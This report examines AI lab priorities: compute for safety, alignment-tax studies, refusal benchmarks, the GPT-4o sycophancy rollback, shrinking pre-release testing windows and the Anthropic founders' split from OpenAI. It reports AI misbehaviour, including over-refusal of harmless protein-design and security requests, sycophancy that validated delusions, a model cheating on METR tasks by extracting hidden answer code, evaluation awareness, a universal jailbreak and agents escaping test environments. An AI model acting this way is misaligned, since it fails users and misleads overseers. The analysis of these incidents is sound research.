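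Pachocki also said that the research organisation's priorities had increasingly "decoupled" from OpenAI's short-term product strategy. Its researchers worked mostly on future systems rather than on ChatGPT as it stood in 2023. Other parts of the interview suggest that research and product priorities were moving closer again. OpenAI's researchers now use its models in their own work, so a better model speeds up their research as well as pleasing customers. Pachocki expected the immediate quality of the models to largely determine the pace of research, and he hoped that this would speed up alignment research too.

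### The end of Sora

In 2026 OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator. Brockman explained the decision in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. He said OpenAI's top two applications were a personal assistant and an AI that can carry out difficult tasks, and that it would not have enough compute even for those.

Sora was also built very differently from the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Brockman called it "a different branch of the tech tree" and said it is very hard to sustain two branches when compute is limited. OpenAI kept its image generator, which is built on GPT technology, so work on one can benefit the other. It gave up the video product but continued the research behind Sora for use in robotics.

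OpenAI was choosing among products here, and it passed over a popular kind of consumer product. That should make us careful with the claim that products always come first at OpenAI. It favored the core GPT models and the applications built on them, which serve both research and revenue. Long-term safety research has the same weakness as Sora, because it can take a lot of compute without directly improving the main product.

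A shortage of chips was probably not the only reason. Brockman also talked about the value of getting everyone to work in the same direction. He admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind in making its coding tools practical for real software projects, where Anthropic had done well, though he believed OpenAI had since caught up. A company in that position might drop a video product even if it had chips to spare, because its engineers and managers have limited attention.

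Brockman said that the pain of deciding how to allocate compute at OpenAI "goes up, not down, over time", after two years in which the company's computing power had grown about 17-fold. Demand had grown too, because better models gave customers more reasons to use them and researchers more experiments worth running. There is little sign here that buying more chips will end the arguments over them.

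### Does any lab publish safety's share?

No frontier lab appears to publish regular figures for the share of its compute or staff that goes to safety. The best recent numbers don't separate safety from other work. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 separates R&D from inference but does not divide R&D further. The $18.8 billion that Anthropic spent in the first nine months of 2026, a figure Sacra takes from the amended prospectus, covers all compute and infrastructure. The 500 people in OpenAI's research organisation range from safety researchers to engineers who speed up training runs.

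The available figures for safety alone are older and come mostly from current or former employees. The figure of 1% to 2% of compute covers one team in 2023 and 2024 and leaves out OpenAI's other safety work. The figure of 25 for the Superalignment team and Kokotajlo's estimate of OpenAI's AGI safety staff both date from 2024, but they count different groups, so they can't be combined into a trend.

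A lab that wanted to publish the percentage of its compute that goes to safety would first have to decide what to count. Suppose it has a million chips and uses half for R&D and half to serve customers. It gives 10,000 to long-term safety research on controlling future models, 15,000 to testing before release, and 50,000 to filters and monitoring for its products. It could truthfully say that safety gets 7.5% of its compute. It could also say that long-term safety research gets 1% of its compute, or 2% of its R&D compute.

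Computing power or rental cost would be a fairer measure of a team's share than the number of chips. The Superalignment team reportedly worked mostly on OpenAI's oldest hardware, so a chip count would have made its share look larger than it was. The lab would also need to report what its teams used over the year, since a budget announced in January may change considerably by December.

Staff figures are similarly hard to interpret, because a lab could count an engineer who does both safety and product work as safety staff, product staff or half of each. Even a rough annual count would be useful if the lab kept its definitions the same and listed long-term research separately. Outsiders could then see whether that research was growing as fast as the rest of the company.

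## Does making a model safer make it a worse product?

Safety training can leave a model worse at mathematics, quicker to refuse harmless requests, or less pleasant to talk to. Researchers call such costs the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra cost of making sure a system is aligned (that it behaves as its makers intend), compared with building an unaligned one. The tax could range from zero, which would leave a developer no reason to release the unaligned version, to the loss of all the system's performance. The term goes back at least to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*.

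In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike wrote that an aligned model may perform worse, cost more to develop, or take longer to reach customers. He suggested measuring the performance tax by how much more compute the aligned model needs to do as well as the unaligned one. If it has to write two answers every time and pick the better one, it needs twice as much compute to run, which is a tax of 100%. Leike thought that even 10% might be too much for a company selling models to developers, who can easily switch to a rival.

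A fourth drawback for consumer chatbots is that people may use a safer model less often, even if it is just as capable. How much these drawbacks matter, especially delay, depends on what rivals are doing.

### A safety method that became a product

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. It was trained to continue text, so it was awkward to use as an assistant. When researchers gave it some code and asked what a particular list in the code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice answers without choosing one.

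Ouyang, Wu and colleagues changed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors first wrote good answers to a range of prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, they trained GPT-3 to write answers that the reward model scored highly, and named the result InstructGPT.

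The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a document, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

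The tax appeared on standard tests, where InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 at answering questions about a passage and translating French into English, among other things. The researchers recovered much of this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original kind of training into the last stage. The revised model beat GPT-3 on one test but still trailed it on two question-answering tests and on translation. Training it took only 60 petaflop/s-days, a measure of total computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. Leike, one of the project's leaders, made a rough guess that the whole effort, including staff and contractors, had cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3.

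The researchers saw RLHF as a step towards aligning much more capable systems. It also turned a capable but unhelpful text generator into something people would pay for, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way. For most customers, this safety work made the product better.

But RLHF did this by training the model to do what users wanted, and some users want harmful things. When explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic output than GPT-3 did. Teaching a model to refuse is a separate task, and it is more likely to make the model a worse product.

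### Does safety training weaken reasoning?

For reasoning models, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as any drop in reasoning performance between the start and end of safety training.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affected the reasoning ability of an open model with 32 billion parameters. Before the training, the model averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science, and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of a set of harmful questions. The researchers then trained it on 1,000 examples of refusals. When each example had a short, fixed thought before the refusal, harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 32.5%. When the examples had long reasoning, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time. Another model lost 8 points on the science test after the long-reasoning training and gave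 harmful answers slightly more often than before.

Losing half its accuracy would ruin a product, but the training was crude. The short-refusal version took ten minutes on eight chips and used only harmful questions paired with refusals.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that much of the damage came from how the training examples were worded. People or other models had written them, so a model learning to refuse was also learning a style of reasoning different from its own. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model reword the examples, then trained it on its own versions. Training on the original short refusals had lowered its accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the reworded ones lowered it only to 48.7%, though its average safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%.

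Most of the performance loss in that experiment came from clumsy training, and rewording the safety examples removed it. The remaining loss of 9 points would still matter to a customer. The safety score also doesn't reflect a rise in unsafe answers, from 1.2% to 8.8%, on a test made up of attempts to trick the model. With another set of safety examples, rewording recovered only 3.4 of the 17 points lost.

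Researchers draw different conclusions from the wider evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the available remedies still leave a slight loss in performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues for measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that safety must reduce usefulness. Adding alignment data during pretraining may harm general capabilities less than adding it at the end, since *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect. Huang's and Xie's experiments used small models and brief training, so they don't show how large the loss is at a frontier lab, where many more people work to reduce it.

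### Refusing harmless requests

A customer gets nothing when the model wrongly refuses a request. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design, five times each. The requests came in sets of three that asked for similar work on different proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, and one that was a toxin or came from a pathogen in the highest risk group. The table shows how often five of the models refused the first and third kinds.

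| Model | Maker | Harmless protein | Highest-risk protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 33.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 3.8% | 17.0% |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6. It could not improve on Opus 4.6 in refusing the highest-risk requests, because Opus 4.6 already refused them all. Many of the refusals of harmless requests seem avoidable, since Grok refused most of the highest-risk requests and helped with nearly all the harmless ones.

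The last column is not a safety ranking, because even the highest-risk requests had a plausible research purpose, and a careful expert might have helped with some of them. When the researchers removed any medical or defensive purpose and asked for plainly harmful work, Gemini refused 96% of the time and the other four models refused every time. The researchers also work for a company that had run into such refusals, which gave them a reason to look for the problem.

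Refusal rates depend heavily on the test. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google nearly 6,000 harmless prompts from collections designed to provoke wrong refusals. The models refused few of the prompts in the classic collections. A lab could cite that result to argue that it had nearly solved the problem of wrong refusals, and a rival could dispute this by citing the models' refusals of the protein requests.

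Even one such refusal can make a software developer angry. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for security weaknesses in the developer's own product. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. An exemption would have meant waiting several days, showing identification and giving up some data protections. The developer objected that criminals can use open models with the safeguards removed. That is a fair complaint, but a filter can't easily distinguish an owner from an attacker who asks about the same code. Anthropic uses the exemption process to try to tell them apart, which replaces some of the burden of refusals with paperwork.

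### The GPT-4o flattery update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, in a way that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's unusually frank account of how this happened.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal shapes the finished model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been keeping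 sycophancy in check.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a new version of ChatGPT that staff called HH. HH did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

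The testers who talked to each new model before launch were less happy, and some told the company that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that these testers worried about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be right if the team discussed the problem internally but the discussion never led to a formal finding.

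OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Executives therefore had good numbers in favor of launching and a few people's unease against it. They launched the model because users had liked it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained. One jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could also validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday, the company changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement,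 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

The company gave more weight to a gain it could measure than to a worry it couldn't, which fits the resource view's point about incentives. Neither account describes a fight over chips or a personal feud. The mistake was also avoidable, since a test for sycophancy would have given the worried staff a measurement to cite too.

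According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored after the withdrawal, from late March, was one that Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. At least until the company could train a new model, it had to choose between those abilities and a less flattering chatbot.

### Engagement and harm

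Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how often the chatbot caused a crisis, or whether some would have happened anyway.

OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may simply use it more, but the result is still a reason to doubt that more use means more benefit.

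OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told reporters that the company pays attention to whether people return because returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". But people also return to things they use compulsively, such as slot machines, so OpenAI can't tell from return rates alone whether its engagement is healthy.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists who compared the two models found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

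Turley's message is good evidence that OpenAI's managers believed safety changes were reducing engagement. We can't tell from it how much engagement those changes lost, because he also cited the strongest competition the company had ever faced, and users were objecting to the new model's tone. A chatbot can be warm without telling people that their delusions are true, and OpenAI seems to have tried to build one that was. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had taken the preference for GPT-4o's warmth into account in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users adjust how warm the chatbot is. Some users were still begging Altman to keep GPT-4o, but if the changes work, part of the lost engagement will have been as avoidable as the lost accuracy in Xie's experiment.

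Engagement can also bring legal costs that don't show up in a count of daily users. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that eight US states are suing OpenAI over risks to vulnerable users. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a separate lawsuit, which alleges that the company prioritises engagement over safety. Even if OpenAI loses these cases, it will pay years after the growth in users, so a manager with a target for December has little reason to think about those costs.

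### Do customers pay for safety?

Businesses have stronger reasons than most consumers to want a safe model. They worry about insults and leaked data, and also about flattery, since a manager who asks a model to review a plan loses money if it praises a bad one.

InstructGPT is still the best evidence that such customers value alignment. Leike wrote that most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to unaligned models of similar size, and probably would even if the unaligned models got much more compute for each answer. But these customers were mainly choosing a model that followed instructions. Leike pointed out that the comparison left out content restrictions, which might make the model worse for legitimate uses.

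Leike's other example suggests that safety measures can make a product less popular. OpenAI launched its image generator, DALL·E 2, with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted. Leike warned that this was only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

Strict safeguards don't seem to have kept Anthropic from attracting customers. Weidener's team measured a high refusal rate for Opus 4.7 in May 2026, and Anthropic took in $11.6 billion that quarter. But protein designers are probably a tiny part of its business, so annoying them would have little effect on revenue. Anthropic's revenue also doesn't show that anyone chose Claude because it was safer. To find out, we would need to see customers choose between versions of a model that differ only in their safeguards, and public evidence of this kind is scarce.

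### Which safety work pays for itself?

Customers will generally pay to avoid harm to themselves, but they have less reason to pay to protect strangers. Training a model to follow instructions and stop inventing facts is therefore profitable, because the person who gets the bad answer is usually the customer. Testing for such faults before launch is profitable too. For example, a sycophancy test would have cost OpenAI much less than publicly rolling back a model update in April 2025.

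Filters that block help with weapons or cyberattacks mostly protect people other than the customer. A lab will want some of them to avoid lawsuits and scandal, but tightening them beyond that point turns away more honest customers. Research that makes filters more precise is a better investment, since it can win back those customers without letting more dangerous requests through. Watching for misuse also takes staff who bring in no revenue. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to read.

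Protecting vulnerable users of a consumer chatbot is harder to classify, because the people at risk are customers and may prefer the harmful version. Protecting them may benefit the company in the long run by reducing lawsuits and building trust, but the company can lose users within weeks.

Long-term research on controlling future models has the weakest commercial case, although RLHF began as alignment research and became the basis of an industry. OpenAI could not keep that benefit to itself. Anthropic and DeepMind were training assistants in a similar way by the time Leike wrote about the three taxes. A lab that funds such research can't count on getting a product from it, or on being the only one to sell that product. Chief executives who care about safety may fund the work anyway, but anyone who looks only at revenue will advise against it.

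## Do launch dates cut safety testing short?

A manager who looks only at revenue will also want release testing to be short. How short testing has become is easier to establish than most facts about AI labs, because companies and their testers often publish dates and sometimes agree on them.

### What happens before a launch

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it tested whether the model could help people make chemical or biological weapons, attack computer systems or speed up AI research. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company also checked how well the model refused harmful requests and resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material it was working on.

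Software can run many of these tests by giving a model thousands of questions or simulated situations and having another model grade the results. Other tests need people. Anthropic had experts probe the biology knowledge of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and ran a trial to see how much the model helped people with virology protocols.

The lab's own staff do much of this work, and outsiders check parts of it. The most prominent outsiders are METR, Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their models, and Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour. OpenAI also asks specialists in fields such as biology to judge what a model can do.

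Testing comes last because testers want the version customers will get. Further training can change how a model behaves, and the filters around it may not be ready until the end. If a lab plans four weeks of testing between the end of training and the launch, and training runs three weeks late, it has to delay the launch or fit the testing into one week.

### From six months to one week

OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, but it has not said how long each had with the model. OpenAI probably spent some of the six months finding testers and fixing the problems they found.

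In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's staff had been given one week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and the company had already invited employees to a party for the new model before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person familiar with the matter told the newspaper.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. It had also held back some multimedia features to do more safety work on them. A member of the team that ran the tests said a week was enough to complete them but admitted the timing had been "squeezed".

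That team had spent the weeks before the tests on dry runs and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. So money and planning can make up for some lost time. They helped less with the review by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the results and advises the leadership. The team had to warn the group that it would have little time for its review.

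The one-week figure also leaves out some of the testing. Outside experts had been trying to make versions of GPT-4o misbehave since early March, about ten weeks before the launch. How long a lab tested a model therefore depends on which tests are counted.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). One tester called this "reckless". City AM reported that some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. When a journalist asked about the report, OpenAI pointed to its newly updated Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards required for different dangerous capabilities.

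miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects published dates that can be used to check the claim. They come from system cards (the safety reports that accompany a model) and testers' own reports. An AI model did most of the compiling and miclchen spot-checked it, so a few details may be wrong. The table combines some of those figures with METR's for two later Claude models.

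| Model | Date | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
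| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Different testers do different jobs, so the fairest comparison is among METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models. METR had about a week in 2024 and early 2025, three weeks for GPT-5 and two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These periods are all much shorter than six months, but they haven't steadily declined, since METR got more time after the Financial Times report than before it. The figures cover only outside testing. OpenAI mostly doesn't publish how much time it gives its own staff, and that could have changed differently.

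### Google's late paperwork

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, a document similar to a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published a six-page card three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". A longer report came out in late June.

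In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". The company later said that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by UK AISI.

The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as a release. Google had labelled the March version a "preview", although the public could already use it, and promised a technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available (*Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, 2025). The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, which would prevent a company from postponing its safety report by calling the model a preview.

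A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor. Google may have finished them in March and been slow to write them up. But until the report appeared, nobody outside Google could check, and millions of people could have been using a model with an undisclosed weakness.

OpenAI, like Google, fell behind on safety reports. Its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) came out on 8 August, almost three months after the model launched. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model".

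### What testers said in 2026

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most test methods and most serious risks. METR (2026) had half that time for Claude Opus 5.5 and spent it on a narrow question, whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to judge whether the model had good or bad intentions. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

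METR was most open about the limits of its work in June, when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did too well for METR to find the upper limit of its abilities. METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

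Other testers had less time and access. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some said they now got days instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model, with capped usage, so they spent some of that time waiting. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* likewise concludes that METR, Apollo and CAISI lack the time and access to test rigorously.

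These complaints may be understated. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries before METR approved them. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information about GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions or tone.

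OpenAI has since started a programme for outside evaluators. Altman had promised them "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Can automated tests replace time?

A lab could defend short testing periods by saying that software now does in hours what once took people weeks, and this is true of much of the work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios, which no human team could do by hand in ten days. Once a lab has built such a test, it can quickly run it on the next model.

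But people still have to work out what the results mean. METR tried to measure how long software tasks could get, in hours of human work, before GPT-5.6 Sol failed half of them. The model kept cheating, in one case by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

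Models also notice when someone is testing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis found that in 43% of the transcripts from the automated audit, the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape something it did, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, and running the same audit on more scenarios would not answer that.

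New tests also take time to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Testers could do some of this work between launches, so delaying each launch is not the only remedy.

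Automation is therefore a reasonable defence of shorter testing for a small upgrade, where the old tests still work and the old results are a good guide. It is a much weaker defence for a model that can do something new, and labs are most eager to launch those models. Even a small upgrade can go wrong in a way the old tests don't cover, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did when it made the model flatter users.

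### Did a deadline ever change a decision?

A rushed week can be miserable for staff and still lead to the right decision. To show that a deadline compromised the safety work, we would want to find a dropped test, a question that nobody answered before the launch, or a warning that managers set aside to keep to the schedule.

GPT-4o doesn't clearly pass that test. Its testers finished their evaluations, and they had expected the model to pass. OpenAI's leaders had also agreed in April that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This fallback plan made the deadline less likely to push out a dangerous model. It also meant that a bad result would change which model OpenAI launched, but probably not the launch date.

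A short schedule seems to have left Anthropic with less evidence about the safety of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received its first version of the model 12 days before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model without knowing whether such an assessment would have found anything serious, and we can't tell either.

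Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI said that it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed this. But AISI could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). It isn't clear that the launch date was the reason, but OpenAI could have waited for AISI to check the fix and chose not to.

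In the clearest case, OpenAI's executives received a warning about weak security months before the company's models escaped their test environments in 2026. The executives cited the release schedule as their reason for continuing, and the harm occurred during the testing itself.

AI labs do sometimes delay or limit launches. OpenAI delayed a model called Astra in August 2026 because of fears that hackers would use it, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it began the release with a small group of partners at the US government's request.

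A rushed launch can also inconvenience a lab's customers. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 with deliberately overbroad cyber filters and said it would reduce false alarms later. Waiting would have let it launch with more precise filters, so in this case the early launch made the safeguards stricter and subjected honest users to more false alarms.

### What dates can settle

OpenAI's critics and its own testing team both say that GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests took one week. That figure therefore doesn't depend on whether Altman is honest, which people who worked with him disagree about and outsiders have no good way to judge. Outside testers had about a week or less with several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, such as three working days at Anthropic. The two companies' leaders are rivals and manage very differently, so a personal feud at OpenAI can't explain the short testing periods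 at both.

Pressure to launch explains the pattern better, but we can't tell from a date who insisted on it or what they believed about the risk. Labs also choose which dates to publish. Some of the shortage of testing time comes from how labs organise the work, since they could test more before the final weeks.

Apollo Research has argued for testing models during development since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test in July 2026. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that checking the final version could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. AISI also favours testing at intervals, for instance whenever a model in training overtakes the best existing one. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from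 internal use.

Earlier tests can also have deadlines, because researchers want to use a new model as soon as it works. annawang (2026) proposes a minimum testing period in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor, then wait at least 10 days, possibly rising to 90, before using it for anything except safety testing. If training ran three weeks late under such a rule, the launch would move back and testers would still have the full minimum period.

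## Why did Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI in 2020?

In December 2020 Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, told the whole company on a video call that he and six colleagues were leaving to start an AI organisation focused on safety. Jack Clark, the policy director, who was also leaving, typed "I love you all" into the chat. OpenAI then removed them from the meeting and locked their laptops, and their screens went black. The journalist Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a book, described the scene in The Atlantic, according to 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*.

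Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders left mainly because OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Hagey's reconstruction for The Wall Street Journal, which also appeared in To Vima, gives far more space to fights over credit, promotion and control. Some of Nolan's sources also mentioned personal conflict. Neither account establishes whether the founders would have stayed without that conflict.

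### Layoffs and the "countries plan"

Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016, when Musk was its main financial backer. The next year Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of every employee and what each had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel.

By the autumn of 2017 Musk was pulling back and OpenAI needed money. Page Hedley, an ethics adviser Amodei had hired, suggested to the leadership that OpenAI could help AI companies and governments work together and avoid an arms race. Brockman thought OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, including Russia and China. Hagey reports that Amodei regarded this as close to treason and considered quitting.

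According to Roose's account, Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI from any private company, so OpenAI might as well sell it to them first. In December 2017, Amodei emailed the two men that the plan would speed up an arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. He also asked how the company could claim to serve everyone after trading access to AGI for funding, according to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026).

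OpenAI says it briefly considered becoming an international project and never considered selling AGI to any country. Brockman also denies seriously considering an auction. Hedley remembers the executives growing more excited about the idea and dropping it only after several employees talked about leaving. However serious the plan was, Amodei's email shows that three years before he left, he was worried about who would control AGI.

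### Who would be in charge

Musk left in early 2018 and Altman took over. Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever after the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay if those two were not in charge, and Altman promised they wouldn't be. Then, in a meeting about reporting lines, Brockman mentioned that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job.

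Altman could have kept both promises, because someone can have the power to fire a chief executive without managing anyone. But Amodei had wanted the two men to have less power, and Altman had given them power over himself. Brockman says the arrangement was informal and that Altman insisted on it for unselfish reasons. Altman denies that he offered it in exchange for the chief executive's job.

The next fight was over whether Brockman could join the project to build the language models that became the GPT series. Alec Radford, who had laid the groundwork for them, led the project with Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Dario, then research director, refused to let Brockman join, and Daniela offered to give up her role if Altman insisted on adding him. At a staff meeting Dario listed his reasons, among them that Radford did not want to work with Brockman. Radford was mortified at being used in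 a fight between executives. Altman and Brockman backed down.

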